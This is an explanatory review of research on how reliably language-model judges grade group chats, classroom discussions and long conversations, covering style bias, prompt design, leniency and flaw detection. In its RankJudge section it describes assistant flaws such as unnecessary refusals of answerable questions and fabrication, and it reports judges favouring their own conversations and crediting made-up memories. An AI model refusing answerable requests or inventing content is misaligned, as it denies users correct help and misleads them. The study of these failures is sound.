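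The judges' preference, unlike people's, rises with the number of GPT-5.1 speakers. The human percentages appear to come from only 24 and 21 annotations, so people might have a modest preference that the test was too small to detect. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain why the judges were unanimous while people split evenly.

Samanta and colleagues compared groups with zero, one and three GPT-5.1 speakers, and every result was 10 to 0. These results show the order of the three groups but not how far apart they are, so they don't support the paper's description of the judges' ranking as precisely proportional to the share of GPT-style utterances.

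The test also doesn't isolate style in the ordinary sense, because a GPT-5.1 speaker brings its own ideas, questions and jokes along with its wording and longer turns. To test wording alone, a researcher would have to keep what each speaker says and change only the wording. Samanta and colleagues claim that the model judges' verdicts depend on whether GPT-5.1 is present far more than people's verdicts do, and the test is good evidence for that. They don't claim that mixing the models made the conversations less coherent.

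This part of the study is the closest to a simulated classroom. When a developer compares two teachers in the same simulator, the same model plays the students in both transcripts, so the transcripts differ mainly in what one speaker, the teacher, says. If a single GPT-5.1 speaker can decide the verdict in a group of three, a teacher who writes long, polished turns might outscore one who says "Go on" and lets the students talk. The study did not test this, and a rubric about teaching might prevent it.

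### The shuffle test

In the second controlled test, Samanta and colleagues took a GPT-5.1 conversation on each of the ten topics and shuffled its utterances. Answers could come before their questions, and replies could follow unrelated remarks, but the words and style stayed the same. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then compared each shuffled conversation with an intact one by Qwen 3 30B on the same topic.

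Both judges preferred the shuffled conversation on all ten topics. Samanta and colleagues take this as strong evidence that judges don't reliably penalise broken turn-taking and that they rely mainly on the style of particular models.

The result may partly reflect the choice of opponent, Qwen, which was the least popular model with people and wrote the shortest utterances. GPT-5.2 had chosen GPT-5.1 in all 50 of its earlier comparisons, including those with Qwen, and Gemini 3 Flash had done so in 48 of 50. Shuffling therefore had to overcome a very large lead to change any verdict. A judge might have penalized GPT-5.1 for the disorder and still put it ahead.

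The test shows that GPT-5.1's style, along with whatever content comes with it, affects these two judges' verdicts more than the order of the utterances does. The judges may still be able to detect the order. Testing that would require them to compare each GPT-5.1 conversation with its own shuffled copy, so that only the order differed. Researchers have long used this design for ordinary prose. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) describes it as the most common test of whether a model can measure coherence, and reports a model that told original texts from shuffled ones with 97.8% accuracy.

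More recent evidence suggests that judges can detect disorder when the prompt asks about it. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the sentences in passages of 100 to 400 words and had Qwen3.5-27B rate their logical consistency, flow and overall quality from 0 to 10. Shuffling moved the average rating by 28 times the normal variation between samples of intact text, while a harmless paraphrase moved it by 0.3 times that variation. This doesn't show how often the judge would catch a single shuffled passage, because averages over hundreds of passages vary very little. The result also may not carry over to a chat among three people, which is harder to follow than a passage by one author.

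The closest test for dialogue is an old one, from *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023), which shuffled the utterances in 200 dialogues and counted how often a model's coherence score dropped by more than a set amount. ChatGPT's score dropped that much in 53.5% of cases and Google's PaLM-2's in 44%, but the highest rate among the five open models was 15.5%. Even in 2023, then, some models' scores were sensitive to order, although the best model missed nearly half of the shuffled dialogues when asked specifically about coherence.

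In the abstract of *Style over Substance*, Samanta and colleagues also write that judges can detect extreme topic drift, yet they call such judges "blind to interactional coherence". Detecting drift requires using something besides style. But a judge could detect it by checking whether the remarks concern the same subject, without checking whether they answer one another. Shuffling doesn't change the subject, so that check wouldn't detect it.

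A conversation in random order should lose to almost any coherent one, but here it won every time. A judge that can't detect the disorder needs replacing, while one that detects it but gives it too little weight might do better with a prompt that mentions order. Either failure does the same damage to choices between models that people have already made using these judges.

### How far the conclusion reaches

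Samanta and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are poorly suited to judging social dialogue "within the specific generation regime studied here". In that regime, groups had three members, agents saw only the last five utterances, and replies were about 20 words long. They also note that they worked only in English, used a fixed set of topics and personas, and didn't test models trained specifically as judges. They would like judges to be trained on human preferences about social conversation, with an explicit penalty for wordiness.

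Elsewhere they suggest that the findings probably extend to any setting where brevity and interruption are signs of quality, such as debate and role-play. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they have no data on those settings. They also had no suitable human conversations for comparison. Everyone in the study chose between two simulated chats, so the results can't show whether a judge would prefer a GPT-5.1 chat to a real one.

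Other studies of social conversation report better agreement. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), five people and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 54 conversations, some human and some simulated, from 1 to 10. o4-mini's scores correlated with people's at 0.55 for consistency and 0.59 for collaborativeness, about as well as people's scores correlated with one another's. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* reports a similar figure of 0.56 for single replies in multi-party dialogue, with a likely range of 0.48 to 0.63.

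A correlation between scores can't be compared directly with a kappa between choices, and sorting good conversations from bad ones is easier than choosing between two similar ones. The studies also differ in the questions they gave their judges. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* used six criteria, including whether a reply was relevant to the conversation so far and suited the speaker's role. Samanta and colleagues asked which conversation was more natural, which was more engaging and which group the judge would rather join. None of those questions mentions turn-taking or whether the replies fit what came before.

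## The case that the result depends on how the grading task is set

Researchers who score classroom discussions have found that the same model can be almost useless or fairly good as a judge, depending on what they ask it to do. If they are right, the poor results for group chat may be partly due to the vague questions the judges had to answer.

### One model, five kinds of prompt

Asano and colleagues took their transcripts from a simulator in which trainee elementary-school teachers practise leading discussions of up to 20 minutes with five student avatars. One human actor plays all five, using voice-changing software and a description of each child (Emily, for instance, is introverted, studious and literal). In the science task, the students work out which household powder a mystery sample is and which of its properties helped identify it. In the maths task, they compare strategies for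 putting fractions in order. There are 157 science and 241 maths transcripts, each with about 100 utterances.

Current and retired teachers rated how coherent each discussion was, meaning how well organised it was, whether it kept to the subject and whether it reached its learning goal in the time available. GPT-4o then rated the same quality from 1 to 3. The researchers tried five ways of asking:

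- The plain prompt contained the human raters' rubric, which describes a typical discussion at each score, and asked for a score with reasons.
- The aspects prompt had the model consider six things in turn before scoring, such as whether the teacher stated a clear goal at the start, moved between ideas at sensible moments and summed up the conclusions. A real discussion can do some of these well and others badly, and then it fits none of the rubric's descriptions.
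- The quotes prompt added to the plain one a request for supporting quotes.
- The negative prompt made the model conclude how far the teacher had failed (mostly, somewhat or seldom), as a cure for leniency.
- The comparison prompt showed the model a second discussion, one that human raters had placed near the middle of the scale, and asked which was more coherent. The model did this with five such references. A discussion earned 3 points for each reference it beat, 2 for each it resembled and 1 for each it lost to, and its score was the average.

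Asano and colleagues developed these prompts on science transcripts. In a first trial on 36 transcripts, scores from the negative prompt correlated slightly less well with human scores than those from the plain prompt (0.47 against 0.50). The quotes prompt ranked the discussions better than the plain one (0.54), but its scores were further from the raters'. The aspects prompt ranked them less well but gave scores closer to the raters', so the researchers combined the quotes and aspects prompts. They then tested the combination, the plain prompt and the comparison prompt on new discussions, running each prompt five times.

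| Prompt | Correlation with human scores, science (36 discussions) | Maths (106 discussions) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Aspects plus quotes | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Comparison with five references | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The plain rubric performed worst in both subjects. In maths it was nearly useless, with a typical error of 0.87 points on a scale two points wide. Using aspects plus quotes reduced that error to 0.64 points.

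Comparison beat aspects plus quotes in science but lost to it in maths. This may be partly luck. With 36 science discussions, the true correlation for the comparison prompt could be between about 0.5 and 0.84, and the result for aspects plus quotes is well within that range. The gap in maths isn't large for 106 discussions either. But there are also reasons to expect comparison to do worse outside science. Asano and colleagues used science transcripts to choose the comparison prompt, and even to decide which of the two discussions should come first in it. All five reference discussions were also middling, so comparing a discussion with them could show whether it was above or below the middle, but not how far. In maths discussions outside the test set, over 90% of the comparison scores fell between 1.0 and 2.2. The model apparently rated most of these discussions no better than the references,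 so the scores do little to distinguish them. Asano and colleagues call this an excessive correction and suggest choosing references differently.

Moving from science to maths lowered the judge's score more than any change of prompt raised it. With the same model, rubric and simulator, the plain prompt scored 0.57 in science and 0.17 in maths, and the best maths result was below the worst science result. Human raters agreed only moderately in both subjects, which limits any judge's score, but their reliability was nearly the same in the two (ICCs of 0.63 and 0.59), so it can't explain the drop. Testing the judge only on science lessons would not have revealed the problem.

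### Leniency towards teachers

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's median score was 2.75 in science and 2.5 in maths, while human raters averaged about 2 in both. A prompt with aspects and quotes lowered the medians to 2.5 in science and 2 in maths, and comparison lowered the scores further.

A lenient judge that adds half a point to every discussion's score can still rank the discussions correctly, so its leniency might not matter to a researcher comparing two simulators. Leniency is a bigger problem for a trainee teacher who needs more practice but is told that her discussion was excellent.

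Later models differ in how leniently they grade. *Elmes* (2026) uses judges to grade language models on teaching tasks such as explaining a topic or tutoring a student. GPT-4.1 often gave scores close to the maximum of 5, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was strict, especially on tutoring. The tested models ranked in mostly the same order whichever judge graded them.

The same judge can also be lenient on one measure and harsh on another. In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score 71 transcripts from Hong Kong kindergartens on CLASS, a widely used observation system that rates classes from 1 to 7. On instructional support, which covers feedback and the development of ideas, GPT-5 averaged 3.2 and trained observers averaged 2.9. On emotional support, GPT-5 averaged 4.7 and the observers 5.5. The observers had watched video, while a transcript leaves out smiles and tone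 of voice, so GPT-5's harshness on emotional support may come from missing information. A single instruction to be stricter would have made its emotional support scores even less accurate.

### The same quote, the opposite conclusion

Developers of practice simulators usually want feedback as well as a score, so Asano and colleagues checked the passages GPT-4o quoted from six discussions. It quoted more passages than the human raters did (4.3 per discussion versus 1.8) and invented none. In five of the six discussions, it picked at least one passage that a rater had also picked.

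GPT-4o sometimes interpreted a passage differently from a human rater. One teacher ended by asking, "Do you all feel like you learned something from this?" The rater cited this line as evidence that the conclusion was minimal, while GPT-4o cited it as evidence that the teacher had summed up important conclusions throughout. GPT-4o also advised her to state the learning goal more clearly, although the rater thought she had set out the task and her expectations.

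In the printed outputs, GPT-4o gave nearly identical verdicts on two science discussions that raters scored 2.6 and 1.4 out of 3. One rater described the ending of the lower-scoring discussion as very weak. In both, GPT-4o faulted the opening and approved of the transitions, the teaching, the new ideas and the summaries. Its verdicts differed only on the sixth aspect, connecting ideas to the goal, where it expressed a mild reservation about the weaker discussion. These are just two examples, and the overall correlations show that the scores did carry information. But the list of aspects may have worked more by lowering GPT-4o's scores generally than by making it notice each fault.

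Quotes may also have little to do with how a model arrived at its score. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, asked nine open-weight models to score the feedback that teachers gave in real maths lessons, from 1 to 7, and to list the ten sentences that most influenced the score. The researchers then deleted those sentences one at a time and had the same model score what was left. Each deletion moved the average score by between 0.003 and 0.039 points. Random deletions moved it even less in the models they checked, so the lists weren't arbitrary. Still, with all ten sentences gone, the average score of the most sensitive model had dropped by less than 0.4. (Rises and falls partly cancel in these averages, so individual scores may have changed more.)

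### Counting moves instead of scoring lessons

A more radical change is to stop asking the model for a score. Tran, Pierce and colleagues, in *Multi-Dimensional Performance Analysis of Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment*, worked with transcripts of 112 real discussions about texts in fourth- and fifth-grade English classes in Texas. The lessons lasted 35 minutes on average. Trained raters had scored them from 1 to 4 on four dimensions:

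- whether the teacher links students' ideas to one another
- whether the teacher presses students for evidence or reasoning
- whether students link their ideas to other students' ideas
- whether students support their claims with evidence or explanation

This rubric scores a lesson by counting how often the behaviour occurs. A lesson gets 4 if the behaviour occurs three or more times, 3 if it occurs twice, 2 if it occurs once or only in a superficial form, and 1 if it never occurs.

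That allowed the researchers to ask the same question in four ways. They could give the model the rubric and ask for the score, ask how many times the behaviour occurred, or ask it to copy out up to three instances and count those. The fourth way was to show the model each turn of the lesson with the four before it, ask whether the behaviour occurred in the last one, and count the yes answers. They also varied the length of the text, using the whole lesson or excerpts of about 1,000 tokens, and in some prompts they included ten examples with the right answers.

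Two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, did the scoring. The team's conference paper, *Analyzing Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment* (2024), first reported the agreement figures. The table gives Mistral's weighted kappas, and Vicuna's are within 0.04 of them. The last row is for an older system built on BERT, a language model that researchers train on labelled data instead of prompting.

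| Method | Teacher links ideas | Teacher presses | Students link ideas | Students support claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the whole lesson | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Count in the whole lesson | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Count in excerpts | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Copy out instances, excerpts | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| The same with worked examples | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
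| Yes or no for each turn | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| The same with worked examples | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Trained BERT system | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Agreement rises by 0.21 to 0.28 from the first row to the best row, with no change to the model. This is the best evidence for the view that the result depends on how the task is set, and it fits the earlier finding that judges do well on narrow questions.

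Tran and colleagues conclude that the form of the question matters most, but in their results the worked examples helped at least as much. Moving from an overall score to yes/no questions without examples raised agreement by 0.07 to 0.16, and adding examples raised it by another 0.12 to 0.14. No prompt without examples beat the BERT system on any dimension. The choice of examples also mattered. For the two student dimensions, the researchers had included near misses, such as a student who mentions a classmate's idea without building on it. When they replaced these with ordinary negative examples, agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.55 on linking and from 0.77 to 0.69 on support. Part of the apparent gain from better prompting therefore comes from human labelling, which has to be paid for.

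The amount of text also changed with the question, since the yes/no prompts always showed five turns and the scoring prompt always showed the whole lesson. When the researchers shortened the text but kept the question the same, Mistral's agreement rose by only 0.01 to 0.06, so length alone probably explains a small part of the gain.

The better methods are slower. On one graphics card, scoring a whole lesson directly took 11 seconds, copying out instances with worked examples took 27 seconds, and going turn by turn with examples took nearly four minutes. None of the methods was very stable. The researchers ran every prompt three times, and all three runs gave the same score for fewer than 37% of lessons, whatever the method or dimension, so they kept the most common answer. Direct scoring was among the least consistent as well as the least accurate.

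Counting works here because the rubric defines quality as a count. Asano and colleagues point out that they couldn't use this method for coherence, since a discussion can consist of sound individual moves without making progress. A developer who wants to use the method first needs to find behaviours worth counting.

### Are links between students harder to judge?

In every row of the table, agreement is lower on the two linking dimensions than on the other two. The team found the same pattern in its earlier work with BERT. Even with the best method, the gap is 0.11 to 0.14, about the same as it was for BERT.

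One explanation is that a link involves two utterances. A judge can often recognise evidence or a request for reasons in a single turn, but to recognise a link it must also find the earlier idea the speaker is taking up. If a student returns to a remark from ten turns earlier, the yes/no prompt doesn't contain that remark.

The judge may have done worse on linking than on pressing because links were rare, rather than because they are harder to recognize. Students got the lowest score for linking in 84 of the 112 lessons, and teachers did in 69, so in most lessons a single false alarm would change the score. Pressing was common, and 80 lessons got the top score of 4 for it. Three instances are enough for a 4, so a judge can miss half the instances in a lesson with many of them and still give the right score. These figures can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of rarity. To separate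 them, a researcher would need to report how often the judge was right about individual links, on a sample with enough of them.

An older study suggests that a judge may not need to understand the links at all. In *Automated Evaluation of Teacher Encouragement of Student-to-Student Interactions*, Ilagan, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2024) worked with 155 transcripts of the mystery-powder task and trained DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, to recognise teacher utterances that encourage students to talk to one another. Given the teacher's words and the reply that followed, it reached a kappa of only 0.28 with the raters' labels. A second system used almost none of the words, relying instead on the number of student turns before the teacher spoke again, the lengths of the turns, and whether phrases such as "turn and talk" occurred. Its kappa was 0.60, and combining the two systems raised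 this to 0.64.

The result was reversed for utterances that encourage students to engage with each other's ideas. Using the words gave a kappa of 0.53, while using measures of overlap between successive student turns gave 0.26. Everyone was discussing the same six powders, so consecutive turns shared a lot of vocabulary whether or not students were responding to each other.

Ilagan and colleagues attribute the success of turn counts to how the simulator works. The avatars seldom talk to each other unprompted, but they do what the teacher says, so several student turns in a row usually mean that the teacher asked for them. Real children interrupt and chat uninvited, so the same counts might work much less well with them. In a simulated classroom, however, a few lines of ordinary code may measure some of the interaction better than a language model reading the teacher's words.

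### A coaching trial as a test of the scores

Studies usually stop at measuring agreement with human raters. Tran and colleagues also asked whether the model's scores alone would have led them to the same conclusions about teacher coaching as the human scores. Their lessons came from a randomised trial of online coaching, which eight of the 31 teachers had received. Human scores showed that the coaching improved how students supported their claims, and that it improved overall quality, a combination of that dimension and the two linking ones.

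The table gives the estimated effect of coaching on growth over time, with the standard error in brackets. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects (p below 0.05).

| Source of the scores | Students support claims | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.30 (0.82)* | 1.29 (0.40)* |
| BERT system | 1.77 (0.70)* | 1.21 (0.32)* |
| Mistral, yes or no for each turn | 2.04 (0.79)* | 0.85 (0.32)* |
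| Mistral, copying out instances | 1.55 (0.76) | 0.61 (0.39) |
| Vicuna, yes or no for each turn | 1.64 (0.79)* | 0.13 (0.37) |
| Vicuna, copying out instances | 2.03 (0.76)* | 0.71 (0.44) |

All four model rows show results obtained with worked examples. In each, the scores agreed with human raters about as well as BERT's or better, but only one row reproduced both findings. Vicuna's turn-by-turn scores beat BERT's on all four dimensions, yet a researcher relying on them would have concluded that coaching had almost no effect on overall quality.

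Tran and colleagues suggest two reasons: the models were further from the human scores on the rare linking behaviours, and their scores were more bunched together than people's. The second can't be a full explanation, because BERT's scores on the linking dimensions were even more bunched. Kappa also counts an error the same whichever lesson it occurs in, so it can't show whether errors differ between coached and uncoached teachers, or between early and late lessons. Errors that differ in these ways distort an estimate of a coaching effect much more than errors that don't.

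With only eight coached teachers, chance can explain why one result is significant and another is not. None of the model scores showed a significant effect in the wrong direction. But the trial shows that the judge with the highest kappa may not be the one that best detects an improvement in teaching.

### Old models and newer ones

The models in these experiments are all out of date. DistilBERT appeared in 2019, Vicuna and this version of Mistral in 2023, and GPT-4o in 2024. Tran and colleagues say their budget kept them from trying stronger models.

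The problem persists with newer models. Fong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the CLASS manual and 16 transcripts with the observers' scores and notes. Its scores on the remaining 71 observations correlated with the observers' at 0.41 for emotional support, 0.20 for instructional support and 0.12 for classroom organisation. They also report a weighted kappa of 0.68, but that figure seems to pool all ten dimensions, and the observers' averages ranged from 2.4 for developing concepts to 7.0 for the absence of negativity. A judge could get a respectable pooled kappa just by knowing which dimensions usually score high, without being able to tell a good class from a poor one.

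The nine models that Bueno and colleagues tested, including a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, did no better. The most accurate was off by 1.02 points on average, whereas giving every lesson the same middling score would have been off by 0.96. Systems the researchers trained on thousands of labelled segments didn't beat the constant score on this measure either. Only one rater scored each segment, so noisy labels may explain these results as much as the models' limitations do.

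*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that the task explains the result. Hardy and Kim had 16 leading models rate real maths lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several styles of prompt. The choice of model and prompt together accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, as the judges of group chat did. Each model's ratings of different aspects also tended to rise and fall together more than the experts' did, as if they all reflected one general impression.

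The 15% figure weakens this case less than it seems to. Hardy and Kim measured error against how much the teacher's students learned over the year, which even experts struggle to judge from a short stretch of one lesson, so much of the variation in error would have come from the lessons whatever the prompt. Their prompts also all asked for a rating, the form that did worst in Texas. A developer who asked about one behaviour in one turn would hope to avoid having a general impression behind every rating.

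Some evidence suggests that newer models do well on such smaller tasks. Tran, Litman and Godley (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Students’ Collaborative Argumentation in Classroom Discussions*, found language models effective at classifying how students collaborate and at identifying their arguments. But none of these later studies compares an overall score with turn-by-turn questions on the same lessons, so it is unknown how much of the gap in the Texas results a current model would close by itself.

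## Do longer conversations make judges less reliable?

Two results described earlier suggest that length is not the main reason judges do badly on whole conversations. Shortening the text without changing the question helped only slightly in the Texas lessons, and the judges in *Audio MultiChallenge* agreed closely with people on conversations of three to eight turns. But a model that does well at that length might still struggle with a hundred turns.

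This question is easy to confuse with whether models get worse at taking part in a conversation as it goes on.

### Taking part and judging

There is good evidence that models perform worse as participants in longer conversations. The title of the prize-winning paper *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* states its main finding. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026), which accompanies the paper, is a set of tools for testing how well models complete tasks over several turns. Users often begin with an incomplete request and fill in the rest later, while most tests give the model everything at once.

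*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models act as therapists for patients played by another model. A judge scored each whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five aspects, such as clinical competence. Every therapist model averaged below 4, and scores were lower in 40-turn conversations than in 20-turn ones.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that the systems deteriorate in longer conversations. That is plausible, but each score depends on three models. The simulated patient may also become less realistic or harder to help after 20 turns. The judge may be stricter with longer transcripts, because they offer more chances to find fault. (Random errors by the judge would not explain the drop, since they would raise some scores and lower others.)

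In a check with 20 simulated patients, three therapist models and four psychologists, the judge did about as well as a psychologist at deciding which of two models had handled the same patient better. Its scores agreed with the psychologists' average 67% of the time, while each psychologist agreed with the average of the other three 59 to 68% of the time. This supports using the judge to compare systems. Psychologists would have to score both long and short conversations to show whether the judge treats them alike.

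*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of decline better, because in one of its tests only the participant has to read a long text. Models received the history of a simulated user's emotional-support sessions (11,000 to 19,000 tokens) and answered questions about it. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 2 by comparing it with a reference answer, without reading the history. Ministral 8B, a small model, averaged 0.56 with 2,000 tokens of history and 0.42 with all of it, even though the full history contained more of the information it needed. The larger Mistral 24B scored 0.80 with 2,000 tokens, 1.04 with 8,000 and 1.01 with the full history.

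A judge of a long conversation also has to find facts in it, so these results suggest that small models may judge long conversations badly. The evidence is indirect, because the models were answering questions rather than judging. The larger model's performance barely dropped.

### One flaw in one turn

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tested the judges themselves. (They are a different group from the Tang and colleagues who built *INSTRUCT-FD*.) GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document, which was a machine learning paper, a text on biomedical research or a company's annual report. One conversation in each pair is sound, and the other has one flaw in one of the assistant's answers. There are seven types of flaw:

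- self-contradiction: a later answer conflicts with an earlier one
- evasion: the answer looks thorough but doesn't give the user what they asked for
- disorganisation: the main point is there but hard to find
- fabrication: the assistant makes up something that the document doesn't cover
- forgotten instruction: the assistant ignores a request from earlier in the conversation
- missing clarification: the assistant guesses what an ambiguous question means
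- unnecessary refusal: the assistant claims not to know something that is in the document

The judge receives the document and both conversations, and the prompt states that exactly one answer is flawed. The judge must name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three are right.

In one pair, a user asks whether certain variables in an image-generation method are learned or simply chosen. The assistant in the flawed conversation explains what the variables do, but says it can't determine from the material whether training adjusts them. The paper says training doesn't adjust them, so the flaw is an unnecessary refusal. GPT-OSS 20B, the lowest-ranked judge, correctly identified the flawed conversation and turn but labeled the flaw "evasion", so it got no credit.

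Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the sound and flawed conversations separately, because a judge could find a flaw edited into a copy just by looking for the difference. Both assistants get the same opportunity to go wrong. For example, if the flawed assistant makes up an answer to an unanswerable question, the sound one also faces an unanswerable question and admits that it doesn't know.

GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs for unintended errors, and 821 of 1,200 passed. The researchers then dropped pairs on which every judge got the same result, pairs they found faulty themselves, and the hardest 5% of the rest. This left 652. They had inspected 120 pairs by hand and found 17 ambiguous or wrongly labelled, mostly among the hardest. If the pairs they didn't inspect are similar, dozens of faulty ones probably remain, and even a perfect judge would lose credit on those.

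To rank the judges, Tang and colleagues treat each attempt as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. In the Bradley-Terry model, a judge $j$ has a strength $\theta_j$, a pair $q$ has a difficulty $\theta_q$, and the probability that the judge gets full credit is

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{\theta_j}{\theta_j + \theta_q}$$

They convert both numbers to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The 21 judges' ratings range from 762 (GPT-OSS 20B) to 1959 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). For a pair rated halfway between those two, the formula gives Gemini a 97% chance of full credit and GPT-OSS 20B a 3% chance.

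### Which flaws the judges missed

Weak judges label too many flaws as evasion, exceeding the true share by up to 41.6 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was within 2 points of the true share for every flaw type. This bias can help weak judges when the flaw really is evasion. In one such pair, all 21 judges named the type correctly and GPT-OSS 20B got full credit, but GPT-5.5, which had written the pair, chose the wrong conversation.

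The weak judges struggle with more than naming the flaw. When Tang and colleagues required only the right conversation and turn, not the type of flaw, the judges' ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.97).

The researchers also had the judges score conversations individually from 1 to 10, using a sample of 100 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations over 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the gap was under 1 point, although the prompt limited scores to 6 for conversations with even a moderate flaw.

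Tang and colleagues report their results by subject, type of flaw and user behaviour, but not by the number of turns or the position of the flaw. The two conversations they print in full have only three exchanges each. Their study shows that many models have trouble finding a single flaw, but it doesn't show that the length of the conversation causes the trouble.

Looking back through the conversation may not be the main difficulty for judges, though. The hardest flaws to detect were missing clarification, with a median rating of 1525, and disorganisation, with 1475, and a judge can usually recognise both from a single exchange. Self-contradictions and forgotten instructions were easier, although a judge can detect them only by comparing an answer with something earlier in the conversation. The easiest were fabrications and unnecessary refusals, at 849 each, which a judge can check against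 the document. A judge rated 1510, such as Claude Opus 4.7, would get full credit on about half of the typical missing clarifications and on 98% of the typical unnecessary refusals.

So whether a judge has something definite to check against seems to matter more than whether it has to look back at earlier turns. But an earlier statement could be much harder to find in a lesson of a hundred utterances than in a conversation of three exchanges.

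Each pair has a label showing which turn is flawed, so anyone with the data could calculate accuracy by position. The result would be hard to interpret because some types of flaw occur only later in a conversation. For example, an assistant can't contradict itself in its first answer. Differences in accuracy between early and late turns would therefore partly reflect differences in the type of flaw.

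### More guidance and a different author

Opus 4.7 came 11th, below the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and in another test it did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Tang and colleagues studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts. One added hints about types that are easy to confuse, one made the model compare the likely types before choosing, one added decision rules, and one had it answer diagnostic questions first. None of them brought Opus 4.7 up to the level that Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 reached with the ordinary prompt. The researchers conclude that developers would do better to switch to a different judge model than to rewrite the prompt.

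This doesn't contradict the classroom results, where the largest gains came from changing the question and adding worked examples. All four new prompts for Opus 4.7 asked for the same three things about the same two conversations, so they show only that extra guidance may not help when the question stays the same.

Opus 4.7 may not have reached the limit of its ability, though Tang and colleagues suggest that it had. It adjusts how much it reasons, and it wrote an average of only 549 tokens per comparison, against 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers think it often settled on an answer too soon. They left every model's reasoning at the default setting, so a higher setting might have helped even though the prompts did not.

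Opus 4.7 also did much better as a judge on conversations it had written. When it replaced GPT-5.5 as the author, it rose from 11th place to 3rd, and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times, and the other judges stayed in almost the same order. This second test used only 107 pairs, so the exact places are uncertain, but both models moved in the direction one would expect if judges do better on conversations they wrote.

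Tang and colleagues call this self-preference. The same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a general preference for its own writing can't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that a model more easily recognises a flaw, such as evasion, when it fits the model's own concept of that flaw. If so, a developer who tests a judge on conversations written by the same model will overestimate how well it grades conversations written by other models.

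### When nearly every score is a five

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on three tasks. Two versions of Mistral 24B produced the graded material. One received a user's full history, and the other received only the past sessions that a search program picked as relevant. The table gives weighted kappas.

| What GPT-4o graded | Full history | Selected sessions |
|---|---|---|
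| 50 answers to questions (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 40 summaries (0 to 5) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 30 conversations (1 to 5) | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Agreement is lowest for whole conversations, but length may not be the cause, because the question and the scale changed too. GPT-4o had a reference to compare each answer and summary with, but none for the conversations, where it also had to rate broad qualities such as emotional support.

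Another reason for the low kappa of 0.19 is that the human raters gave most conversations the top score. When nearly all the scores are the same, kappa can be low even if agreement is high. For that version of Mistral, GPT-4o and the human raters gave exactly the same score in 26 of 30 cases (86.7%).

An invented example shows how this works. A person and a judge each give 27 of 30 conversations a 5 and the other three a 4. They agree on 25 of the fives and one of the fours, which makes 26 out of 30. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the conversations, so

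$$\kappa = \frac{0.867 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.26$$

Now suppose that they agree on 26 fives and no fours, and still disagree on four conversations, two in each direction. Agreement is 86.7% as before, but kappa drops to −0.07. A single conversation has made the difference between slight agreement and none. (The published figure is a weighted kappa, so its arithmetic is a little different, but it has the same weakness.)

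Chen and colleagues also blame the low kappa on scores clustering at the top of the scale. They then take the high exact agreement as a sign that GPT-4o captures meaningful distinctions. That doesn't follow, because a judge that gave every conversation a 5 without reading it could agree with people just as often. Neither figure can show whether a judge can tell good conversations from bad ones if the sample has hardly any bad ones.

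GPT-4o's scores as a judge were also clustered. It gave conversations by GPT-4o a perfect 5.00 for memory, personalisation and emotional support, whether the model had the full history or only selected sessions. According to a separate check by Mistral 24B, those conversations used only 35 to 38% of the most relevant facts about the user. When models had no access to the history, GPT-3.5 scored 2.95 for memory and GPT-4o only 1.84. Chen and colleagues attribute such high scores without the history to made-up experiences, which means the judge was giving credit for false memories.

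### "Long" dialogues with short histories

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) conclude in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* that LLM judges are weak evaluators of longer conversations. They hired professional writers to write dialogues between a user and an assistant on topics such as choosing a phone or solving a maths problem. The dialogues averaged about 11 turns. At each turn, a model wrote its own version of the next line. Five people compared that line with the writer's for content and style, and said whether it was a reasonable way to continue.

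The researchers had an unnamed LLM judge read the conversation so far and both lines. They tried four forms of output and correlated each with the human ratings.

| Judge's output | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Yes or no, with explanation | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Score from 1 to 5, with explanation | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

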